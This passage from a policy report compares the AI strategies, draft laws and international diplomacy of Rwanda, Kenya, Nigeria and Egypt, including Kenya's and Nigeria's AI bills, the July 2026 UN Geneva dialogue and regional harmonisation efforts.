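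Funding is the weak point of Nigeria's strategy. Nairametrics' *Funding gap threatens Nigeria's AI growth despite strong implementation* (2025) reports Tech Labari's finding that the strategy has no explicit budget lines and relies on outside partners. NCAIR's *NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story* (2026), a progress review from the national AI centre, reports $1.85 billion in AI-related investment commitments, of which about $1.6 billion is for data centres, including commercial ones. A government fund for AI start-ups, set up with Google, holds 100 million naira, or roughly $70,000.

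Nigeria has its own language model too, N-ATLAS, which covers the country's three major languages and Nigerian-accented English. The OECD reports that the government considers training the largest models too expensive and puts more emphasis on good data and on models for particular fields such as farming, health and law.

Kenya and Nigeria finished their plans after the AU adopted its strategy in July 2024, but it is doubtful that even these plans count as domestication. According to The Standard, Kenya aligns its strategy with the AU's Agenda 2063, which is a general development plan. Buza and Taha list UNESCO's ethics recommendation, a US risk framework and the Bletchley Declaration among the documents Nigeria explicitly references. The bibliography in Nigeria's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) gives 13 June 2024 as the access date for dozens of online sources, five weeks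 before the AU adopted its strategy, so much of the groundwork was complete before there was a continental strategy to apply.

### The law as it stands

None of the four countries had a comprehensive AI law in July 2026, according to Buza and Taha's survey, and none is known to have passed one since. Kenya and Nigeria have bills in parliament. In June 2026, allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026) described Egypt as only "mulling" one.

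| | Rwanda | Kenya | Nigeria | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest plan | National AI Policy, 2023 | Strategy 2025–2030, with a roadmap | Strategy 2025–2029, final in September 2025 | Second strategy, 2025–2030 |
| Who leads | ICT ministry; new National AI Agency | ICT ministry; the bill proposes a commissioner | Communications ministry and NITDA | National council under the Cabinet |
| Rules already in place | Data protection law; ethics guidelines | Data Protection Act 2019 | Data Protection Act 2023; central bank standards | Data protection law; governance framework |
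| AI bill in parliament | None known | Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 | Digital economy bill with AI rules, plus several AI bills | None known |
| Main duties in the bill | Not applicable | Assessments before launch, five years of records, labels on AI-generated media | Risk classes, transparency, yearly assessments for high-stakes uses | Not applicable |

Kenya's bill had its first reading in the Senate on 2 April 2026, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). Senator Karen Nyamu sponsors the bill, while the government has a separate draft policy on AI and emerging technologies that was still out for public comment in July. The courts have added some pressure, with the High Court issuing an order in February on a petition arguing that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatens privacy and equality, according to the news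 site iAfrica.

Kenya's AI bill would create an AI Commissioner with power to inspect systems, see training data, investigate complaints and keep a public register of high-risk systems, according to TechCabal's *Kenya's AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026). On the commissioner's advice, the ICT minister would classify risks in fields such as health, finance, security and employment. Offenders could go to prison or pay a fine, which Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office with Ksh.5M fine* puts at 5 million shillings, about $39,000.

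Nigeria's leading proposal is the National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, most of which concerns electronic contracts and paperless government. Its AI provisions would make NITDA a "super-regulator", in the words of WeeTracker's *Nigeria Moves To Enforce Strict AI Rules Amid Adoption Challenges* (2026). Lawmakers have not settled who should regulate AI, however, and other bills would give the job to a new National AI Commission or a National AI Regulatory Authority. A NITDA-led system would be hard to reconcile with the strategy's promise of an independent regulator.

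Nigeria's bill has repeatedly been expected to become law soon. In November 2025, the National Assembly Library Trust Fund expected it to reach the president that week (*Digital Economy Bill Poised for Presidential Assent*, 2025). In January 2026, WeeTracker expected it to become law by March. In July, Shuaib Salisu, chairman of the Senate's ICT committee, said it was at third reading and would become law within weeks (ThisDay, *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks*, 2026). He attributed the latest changes to a UN convention on cybercrime. No report of the bill's passage has followed.

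Nigeria has no AI law, but other rules restrict how companies use AI. The Data Protection Act gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, and lets them ask for human review. A directive in force since September 2025 also requires companies to assess the risks of automated decisions, test AI tools in low-risk settings before using them, monitor them afterwards, and drop any whose risks they cannot reduce. This is close to the AU's advice to use existing laws first.

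### Would a company face conflicting rules?

If the two main bills passed as described, finance would count as a sensitive field in both Kenya and Nigeria, so a lender using one AI model to approve small loans in both countries would have to meet two sets of requirements. According to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), Kenya would require a risk assessment and a human rights assessment before launch, plus five years of records on training data, inputs, outputs and performance. Nigeria would require an assessment every year. These requirements would not conflict, so the lender could comply with both by doing one thorough assessment before launch, repeating it annually and keeping the records. It would still have to deal with two regulators and two sets of forms, which is expensive for a small firm.

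Data storage rules could create a real conflict. Another Nigerian bill, SB 722, would require companies to store Nigerian users' data in Nigeria. Suppose the lender had trained its model on borrowers from both countries, and Kenya's commissioner asked to see the training data. Some of it would be in Nigeria, and the lender could be in breach if Nigerian law did not let it share those records abroad. Buza and Taha note that the full texts of Nigeria's AI bills are not public, so companies cannot yet check how such rules would work together. The lender could avoid the problem by training a separate model for each country, but it would lose the advantage of pooled data, which the AU wants African start-ups to have. If the lender expanded into Rwanda, it would face a storage rule that already applies.

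Most of the other differences between the four plans come from timing and capacity. Egypt is on its second strategy, while Nigeria is in the second year of its first. Kenya's plan includes a cost estimate, while Nigeria's lists investments made by others. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that national strategies across Africa tend to choose the same fields, mainly agriculture, government services and health. The strategies also share some contributors. Nigeria's list of contributors includes one person each from Qhala and C4IR Rwanda, two of the three bodies behind the Kigali Declaration, as well as employees of Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei.

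Similar aims can still divide countries. Kenya wants to be the continent's leading AI hub, and Nigeria wants to be a regional and global leader. They cannot both come first, and money spent on a data centre in Nairobi is not available for one in Lagos. An expert cited by iAfrica says African states still compete for the foreign investment that would make them AI hubs. This rivalry divides them more seriously than most of the differences in their rules, because better-drafted policies cannot remove it.

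### The argument over copying Europe

Kenya's bill borrows heavily from the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and sets stricter duties for riskier ones. In an analysis for allAfrica, technology law scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u agree that Africa needs AI legislation but object to this approach. Their first worry is that governments are adding laws while leaving earlier ones unenforced. Many African states have passed data protection laws without setting up or funding the authorities meant to apply them.

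Yilma and Mutung'u also worry that the European rules may not suit African countries, because the rules assume mature digital markets, well-funded regulators and people who know their rights. They want lawmakers to begin with what AI is doing in their own countries: who gains when the state uses it in policing or welfare, who controls the data, and who suffers when a system is wrong. They give the example of content moderation systems, which work poorly in African languages.

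Kenya's bill has this kind of flaw. Many Kenyan developers adapt open models from abroad for farming, lending or health care. Techweez (2026) points out that the bill would require them to keep audit trails for training data they have never seen, and would punish them if they could not produce the records. The original developer might have the records, but is usually beyond the reach of a Kenyan regulator. The EU's decision in July 2026 to postpone its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027 is another reason for caution. If Kenya passed its bill quickly, a new Kenyan office could be enforcing duties of this kind before the EU does.

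African states still have good reasons to borrow from the EU's AI law. When rules get stricter as risk increases, a regulator with few staff doesn't have to inspect everything. The OECD considers such rules a practical basis for African countries, and the AU also recommends them. *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa*, by Okolo, Abiero and Musoni, notes that the EU's law also applies beyond Europe, so an African company that sells there may need to meet European standards anyway. If African states all copied from one source, their laws would also fit together better than if each wrote its own, so the EU might do more to harmonise African AI law than the AU has.

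Nigeria's 2019 data protection regulation closely followed the European one. iAfrica credits it with raising awareness of privacy but reports that analysts found it was weakly enforced and left out local priorities, such as children's rights. Kiito Shilongo, a technology policy fellow at Mozilla, says in the same article that the biggest risk is writing rules without the communities they are supposed to protect, more than borrowing rules from elsewhere. This seems the better objection, since Kenya could keep the European risk classes and still rewrite the duties for developers who adapt other people's models.

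### From plan to practice

A national plan is good evidence of what a government wants to be seen doing and which ministry has won control of AI policy, but it is not a reliable guide to spending or enforcement. Tech Labari found that most African strategies lack indicators or reporting systems, and that only a few governments have multi-year AI budgets.

Nigeria has published enough to compare its plans with their results. Its programme to train three million people in technical skills began in November 2023 and had trained a little over 135,000 by April 2026, or 4.5% of the target. The government approved a National AI Trust of experts and ministers in February 2025, but the minister did not present its vision until June 2026, at a workshop in London, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Artificial Intelligence Trust*. Tijani writes in the two-year review that not every activity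 in it "can or should be attributed directly to the Strategy document itself".

National plans can also omit existing policy. One of Nigeria's most concrete AI rules comes from its central bank, which adopted standards for automated anti-money-laundering systems in June 2025, three months before the final national AI strategy appeared. Banks and payment companies must use such systems from March 2028, and the standards require yearly independent checks on the accuracy, fairness and bias of any AI models in them.

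## How African states act in negotiations and with outside partners

Rwanda, Kenya and Nigeria signed joint statements at the first three international AI summits, while the AU Commission signed only the one from the Paris summit. Egypt signed none of these statements, but it adheres to the OECD's AI principles and belongs to BRICS, a bloc of emerging economies whose leaders issued a statement on AI in 2025.

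### Who has signed what

The AI summits began in 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain, where governments discussed the dangers of the most advanced AI. Later hosts widened the agenda, and the joint statement from the 2025 Paris summit was mainly about inclusive and sustainable AI.

| Text or body | Rwanda | Kenya | Nigeria | Egypt | AU Commission | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Governments invited by Britain |
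| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Invited governments |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Summit participants |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Countries and international organisations |
| OECD AI principles | No | No | No | Yes | No | OECD members and governments that ask to adhere |
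| BRICS leaders' statement on AI, 2025 | No | No | No (partner country) | Yes | No | BRICS members |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024 | No | Yes | No | No | No | Invited governments |

The Kigali Declaration has a wider reach than any of these. All four countries and the AU appear on the list of signatories that AI Expo Africa reproduces.

Egypt is not known to have refused to sign any of the summit statements it is missing from. Britain chose the guests at Bletchley, and Egypt did not attend. The United States and Britain took part in the Paris summit and then declined to sign its statement. Neither the four African countries nor the Commission is known to have done anything similar. Kenya's seat in the safety network also depended on an invitation. The OECD principles are the only case in the table where a government can apply on its own initiative, and even there,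 not applying is a weak sign of disagreement.

The texts are also compatible, since Brazil, China and India, all BRICS members, signed the Bletchley Declaration. The differences between Egypt and the other three therefore reflect which meetings each government attended more than what it wants from AI rules.

### Geneva, July 2026

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every member state could take part, so invitations mattered much less than at the summits. The meeting could not make binding decisions. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026), published days beforehand, described the meeting as an important opportunity for Africa if its delegations arrived with a coordinated position and insisted on the AU's framework as a reference point.

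African states brought a joint statement to the meeting. Uganda's minister of state for ICT said that Uganda aligned itself with "a statement delivered on behalf of the African Group", the group through which African states coordinate at the UN. The remark appears in the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. It is good evidence that the statement existed, but does not show what the group asked for or how much negotiation went into the text.

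A common position demands more of states than a joint statement, because they agree on it in advance and all defend it afterwards. The AU was preparing one on AI and its effects on peace, security, democracy and development. In April 2026 the AU Peace and Security Council asked the Commission to "expedite the finalization" of it, but no finished version is known to have reached Geneva.

Ministers from eleven African countries spoke on the second afternoon, and their requests were similar. Malawi's minister asked for investment in energy, computing power and skills, and complained that small countries must meet the same high standards as large ones without their scale. Namibia's minister wanted shared infrastructure, including regional AI hubs, and perhaps a fund for developing states. Zimbabwe's minister backed the UN Secretary-General's call for a global AI fund and proposed that countries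 recognise each other's AI ethics standards. Of the eleven, only Uganda's minister mentioned the African Group. Kenya, Nigeria and Egypt did not speak that afternoon, but little can be concluded from this because the session continued a speakers' list from the day before and ran out of time.

Ministers also seemed to disagree over data. Mali's minister defended the sovereign right of countries in the global South to collect, store and analyse their own data. Rwanda's ICT minister, Paula Ingabire, was more worried about barriers inside Africa, saying that companies struggle to grow "when every market has a different rulebook". The two aims can coexist, but strict rules on keeping data within national borders would add to the fragmentation Ingabire described. The Peace and Security Council had leaned towards Mali's position in April, when it favoured industrial policies that support data localisation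 and the disclosure of source code.

Ingabire also cited the Kigali Declaration as proof that Africa was harmonising its rules. She said 49 countries backed it, three fewer than the organisers listed.

The African ministers shared most of their common positions with other developing countries. Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a UN bloc of developing countries to which most African states belong. According to the text published by the Group of 77 (2026), the bloc considers AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It asked for permanent support for capacity-building, voluntary financing, technology transfer and respect for each country's "policy space", or freedom to choose its own policies. A Malawian or Namibian minister could have made the same requests without an AU strategy. To have a distinct position, African states would need to add something, such as a shared demand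 on African languages or a common rule on data.

African states can also speak through more than one bloc. Egypt and nine other AU members belong to the League of Arab States. Saudi Arabia spoke for the League at a UN briefing on AI before the Dialogue, according to a statement by the UAE Mission to the UN. Senegal's minister spoke in Geneva on behalf of a network on AI capacity-building that Saudi Arabia and Kenya had started and that includes Brazil, China, Germany and Rwanda.

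Uganda's minister aligned Uganda with the African Group's statement, much as Germany's minister, who spoke in a national capacity, aligned Germany with the EU's. A senior Commission official gave the EU's statement for the Union and all its member states (European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026)). The main difference is that the EU already has a common AI law and the African Group has no equivalent. A foreign government that hears the EU's statement therefore knows that its companies must follow that law to sell in Europe.

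Individual African governments also made their own cases at the UN. In June, Morocco's ambassador, Omar Hilale, called for an inclusive global framework (Whitehead (2026), *Morocco's UN Envoy Calls for Inclusive Global AI Governance*). In September, South Africa wanted the General Assembly to commit to developing one (Whitehead (2026), *South Africa Seeks UN Commitment to Global AI Governance Framework*). These calls are similar enough to suggest that a joint African proposal was possible. A senior Kenyan official chaired the launch of the UN Dialogue, and Kenya has offered to host a regional centre of excellence, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya takes centre stage in shaping Africa’s AI future*.

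### The case for coordinating early

Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, argues that Africa can influence AI rules without matching the largest powers in technology. She starts from the legal scholar Anu Bradford's account of three "digital empires": the United States, led by private companies; China, which combines state direction with industrial capacity; and the European Union, which relies on regulation. Spiniello accepts that this account explains why decisions in Washington, Beijing and Brussels affect other countries, but objects that those countries appear in it mainly as recipients of somebody else's rules, platforms or equipment.

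She offers the Continental Strategy as a counterexample, read together with the Malabo Convention, the AU's data policy framework and an African declaration on free expression. In her view, the strategy shows how states might set shared priorities and coordinate their positions "before international negotiations reach their final stages". She does not claim that this makes the AU a fourth empire. She asks how it can influence rules when almost everyone may take part in the talks but a few powers control the infrastructure, the agenda and the concepts.

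Delegates decide early in a negotiation which subjects a text will cover. If African delegates have agreed by then that it should address how well AI works in African languages, for example, they can get the subject into the first draft. Later, delegates mostly bargain over wording, and a country with little to offer in exchange has trouble adding a new subject.

This argument is convincing about agendas, and the strategy's planned workshops on common positions would be the obvious way to act on it. It is less convincing about enforcement. Companies follow European rules because they want European customers, but African states have not yet set common AI rules for their combined market. The discussions in Geneva were also a poor test of the argument because delegates were exchanging views, not negotiating a treaty.

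### A "third path" from Nairobi

Two months before Geneva, African leaders met the French president, Emmanuel Macron, at the Africa Forward Summit in Nairobi. The summit's declaration of 12 May 2026 includes what People Daily's *Forward Summit declaration* (2026) describes as a "third path" for digital technology and AI. It aims to reduce dependence on a few dominant technology powers by investing in the infrastructure AI needs, including broadband, regional data centres, cloud services and computing. The leaders also want African language models, local datasets and open-weight AI systems.

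The declaration builds on AU policy, referring to the Continental Strategy, the AU's data framework and the digital trade protocol of the African free trade area. People Daily attributes its adoption to leaders at the summit but doesn't name the countries, so it is unclear how its support compares with the 52 states listed in Kigali. The newspaper reports no funding amount or deadline, and no law, fund or data centre is known to have come from the declaration since.

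France is home to Mistral, which develops AI models and would presumably like African customers. An African government that moved from an American supplier to a French one would have diversified without becoming self-reliant. The commitment to open-weight systems could do more for self-reliance, since a government with a copy of a model can keep using it even if its relations with the developer worsen.

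In May 2025, AU and EU ministers committed to aligning their AI governance frameworks on the basis of shared values, according to *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules* by ECDPM, a think tank that studies relations between Africa and Europe. ECDPM notes that both sides still need a roadmap with milestones.

### Deals with companies and foreign governments

The four countries have chosen different partners. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, announced a $1 billion package for Kenya, including a geothermal-powered data centre. The same month, the Chinese company Huawei opened a public cloud region in Cairo, Egypt. Rwanda has concentrated on access to models. In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced $50 million for AI in African health clinics, starting in Rwanda. In February Anthropic signed a memorandum with the Rwandan government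 covering health, education and public services. Nigeria's government has its small start-up fund with Google.

These figures are not directly comparable, because Kenya's is a headline sum for a package of projects and Rwanda's is part of a programme for several countries. Nor does an announcement prove that the money has been spent. Still, they show that none of the four countries has tied itself to one foreign power as a matter of continental policy, and that American companies are involved in three of them.

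The AU Commission signed a memorandum with Google on 17 February 2026, which both sides describe as anchored in the Continental Strategy, according to CIO Africa's *AUC Signs Partnership With Google To Advance Africa’s AI & Digital Capacity* (2026). The Commission is supposed to help governments agree on common terms, and it now has a relationship with one of the companies they may have to bargain with. This could be useful if the Commission obtained terms that every member state could use, but less so if the memorandum simply gave Google an advantage over its competitors.

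The United States aims for bilateral agreements. Its representative in Geneva hoped that spreading the "full AI stack" (the whole set of technologies behind AI) to partner countries would create an opportunity for "bilateral diplomacy". An African government that wants American computing power will probably have to negotiate for it alone.

*Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure* (Ndege, 2026) describes how AI policy in Africa has moved in a few years from ethics, digital literacy and support for start-ups to cloud infrastructure, sovereign data and regional computing. It presents this as a race to catch up with the rest of the world. Neighbouring countries can easily end up racing each other as well, because a company that builds one large data centre for a region has to choose one country to host it.

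### Influence without a signature

Foreign powers also affect African policy without a deal. In their November 2026 paper for ECDPM, Okolo and colleagues write that the reach of European law, US-China competition, and the international AI safety summits shape how African states govern data and AI.

The EU's influence comes partly from the "Brussels Effect", in which its standards spread because companies want access to its market (Tech Policy Press' *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices*). The summits influence policy more through ideas. Nigeria signed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement from Britain, and later cited it in its national strategy. Competition between the United States and China matters most for equipment and finance.

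Okolo and colleagues conclude that African governments need to work on data infrastructure, capable institutions, regional coordination and ethical accountability at the same time. Regional coordination makes sense because a single African country has little chance of changing the European law or American export policy they describe.

### The regional blocs

East African Community (EAC) ministers were considering a draft AI strategy in November 2026, as Whitehead (2026) reported in *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*. The strategy aims for a common regional approach, but it is not clear which national rules it would harmonise. Data storage would be a good place to start, because Rwanda's restrictions on storing personal data abroad already affect companies that work across the region.

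The draft is important because the EAC includes Kenya and Rwanda as well as Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, two of the three AU members missing from the Kigali Declaration. If all of them accepted a regional strategy, Rwanda and Congo would come under the same AI policy despite their conflict.

EAC ministers earlier approved a basic AI course for university students of all subjects, but directed member states to "consider" adding it to their degrees, according to The Observer's *EAC ministers approve AI module for university students* (2026). Since the bloc left even a shared course optional, it probably won't adopt binding rules on AI products soon.

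The Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA) also wants to harmonise the AI policies, standards and regulations of its 21 members. It began consultations on national strategies in July 2026, starting with Kenya and Zambia (Whitehead (2026), *COMESA Launches National AI Strategy Consultations Across 21 Member States*). The Kenyan newspaper The Standard reports that the bloc is developing frameworks for the safe and inclusive use of AI (Waitathu, *Comesa member States moot harmonised AI framework*).

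Kenya and Rwanda belong to both the EAC and COMESA, Egypt belongs only to COMESA, and Nigeria belongs to neither. Kenya could therefore have to reconcile its own AI bill with an EAC strategy, a COMESA framework and the Continental Strategy. Regional blocs can reach agreement more easily than the whole AU because they have fewer members. But if the blocs do not coordinate with each other, they could replace differences between countries with differences between regions.

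### Do separate deals matter?

Critics of separate deals worry mainly about bargaining power. TechTrendsKE's *The African Union Turns to Google on AI as Global Investment Accelerates* argues that negotiating separately weakens African governments' position, which the AU Commission could strengthen by harmonising procurement standards, requiring systems to work together and insisting on data protection. Research ICT Africa also warns against "selective incentives" that draw African states into the rivalry between larger powers.

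Suppose a cloud company plans one data centre for East Africa, and two governments compete for it by offering lower taxes, then cheaper land, then looser data rules. The winner gets the data centre on worse terms than it could have had, and the loser may still end up renting computing from the same company. If the two governments had first agreed on a minimum tax rate and common data rules, the company could not have played them off against each other. A large country should do better in such a contest because it has more customers to offer. Rwanda is a partial exception, since it has attracted two leading AI developers despite its small market.

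The more relaxed view is that African states can share aims and still choose their own partners. *AI rules are being written now*, an opinion piece published in Namibia, argues that a collective voice "should not be mistaken for unanimity" and means coordinated influence. Lacina Koné of Smart Africa similarly said at the IGF in 2025 that national AI policies could differ as long as they fitted together. The Continental Strategy allows this by making each state responsible for domesticating it, although the African Union also describes the strategy as a call for "unified national approaches". European governments also compete for data centres, but they have a common AI law.

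The relaxed view fits the diplomacy better because African ministers in Geneva made similar requests, and no government is known to have opposed a position it had accepted as part of the African Group. The critics have the stronger case on infrastructure because the parties are unequal and no African bloc is known to have negotiated a shared purchase of computing power.

The damage from separate deals depends on their terms. A government that agrees on where to put a data centre can still adopt common African rules later, but it may not be able to if it commits a ministry to a single company's software for ten years or lets the company keep public data abroad. Many agreements are unpublished, so outsiders often know who signed and for how much, but not what the government gave up. Knowing the partner may not reveal the terms, because governments may have accepted nearly identical terms from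 different partners and very different terms from the same company.
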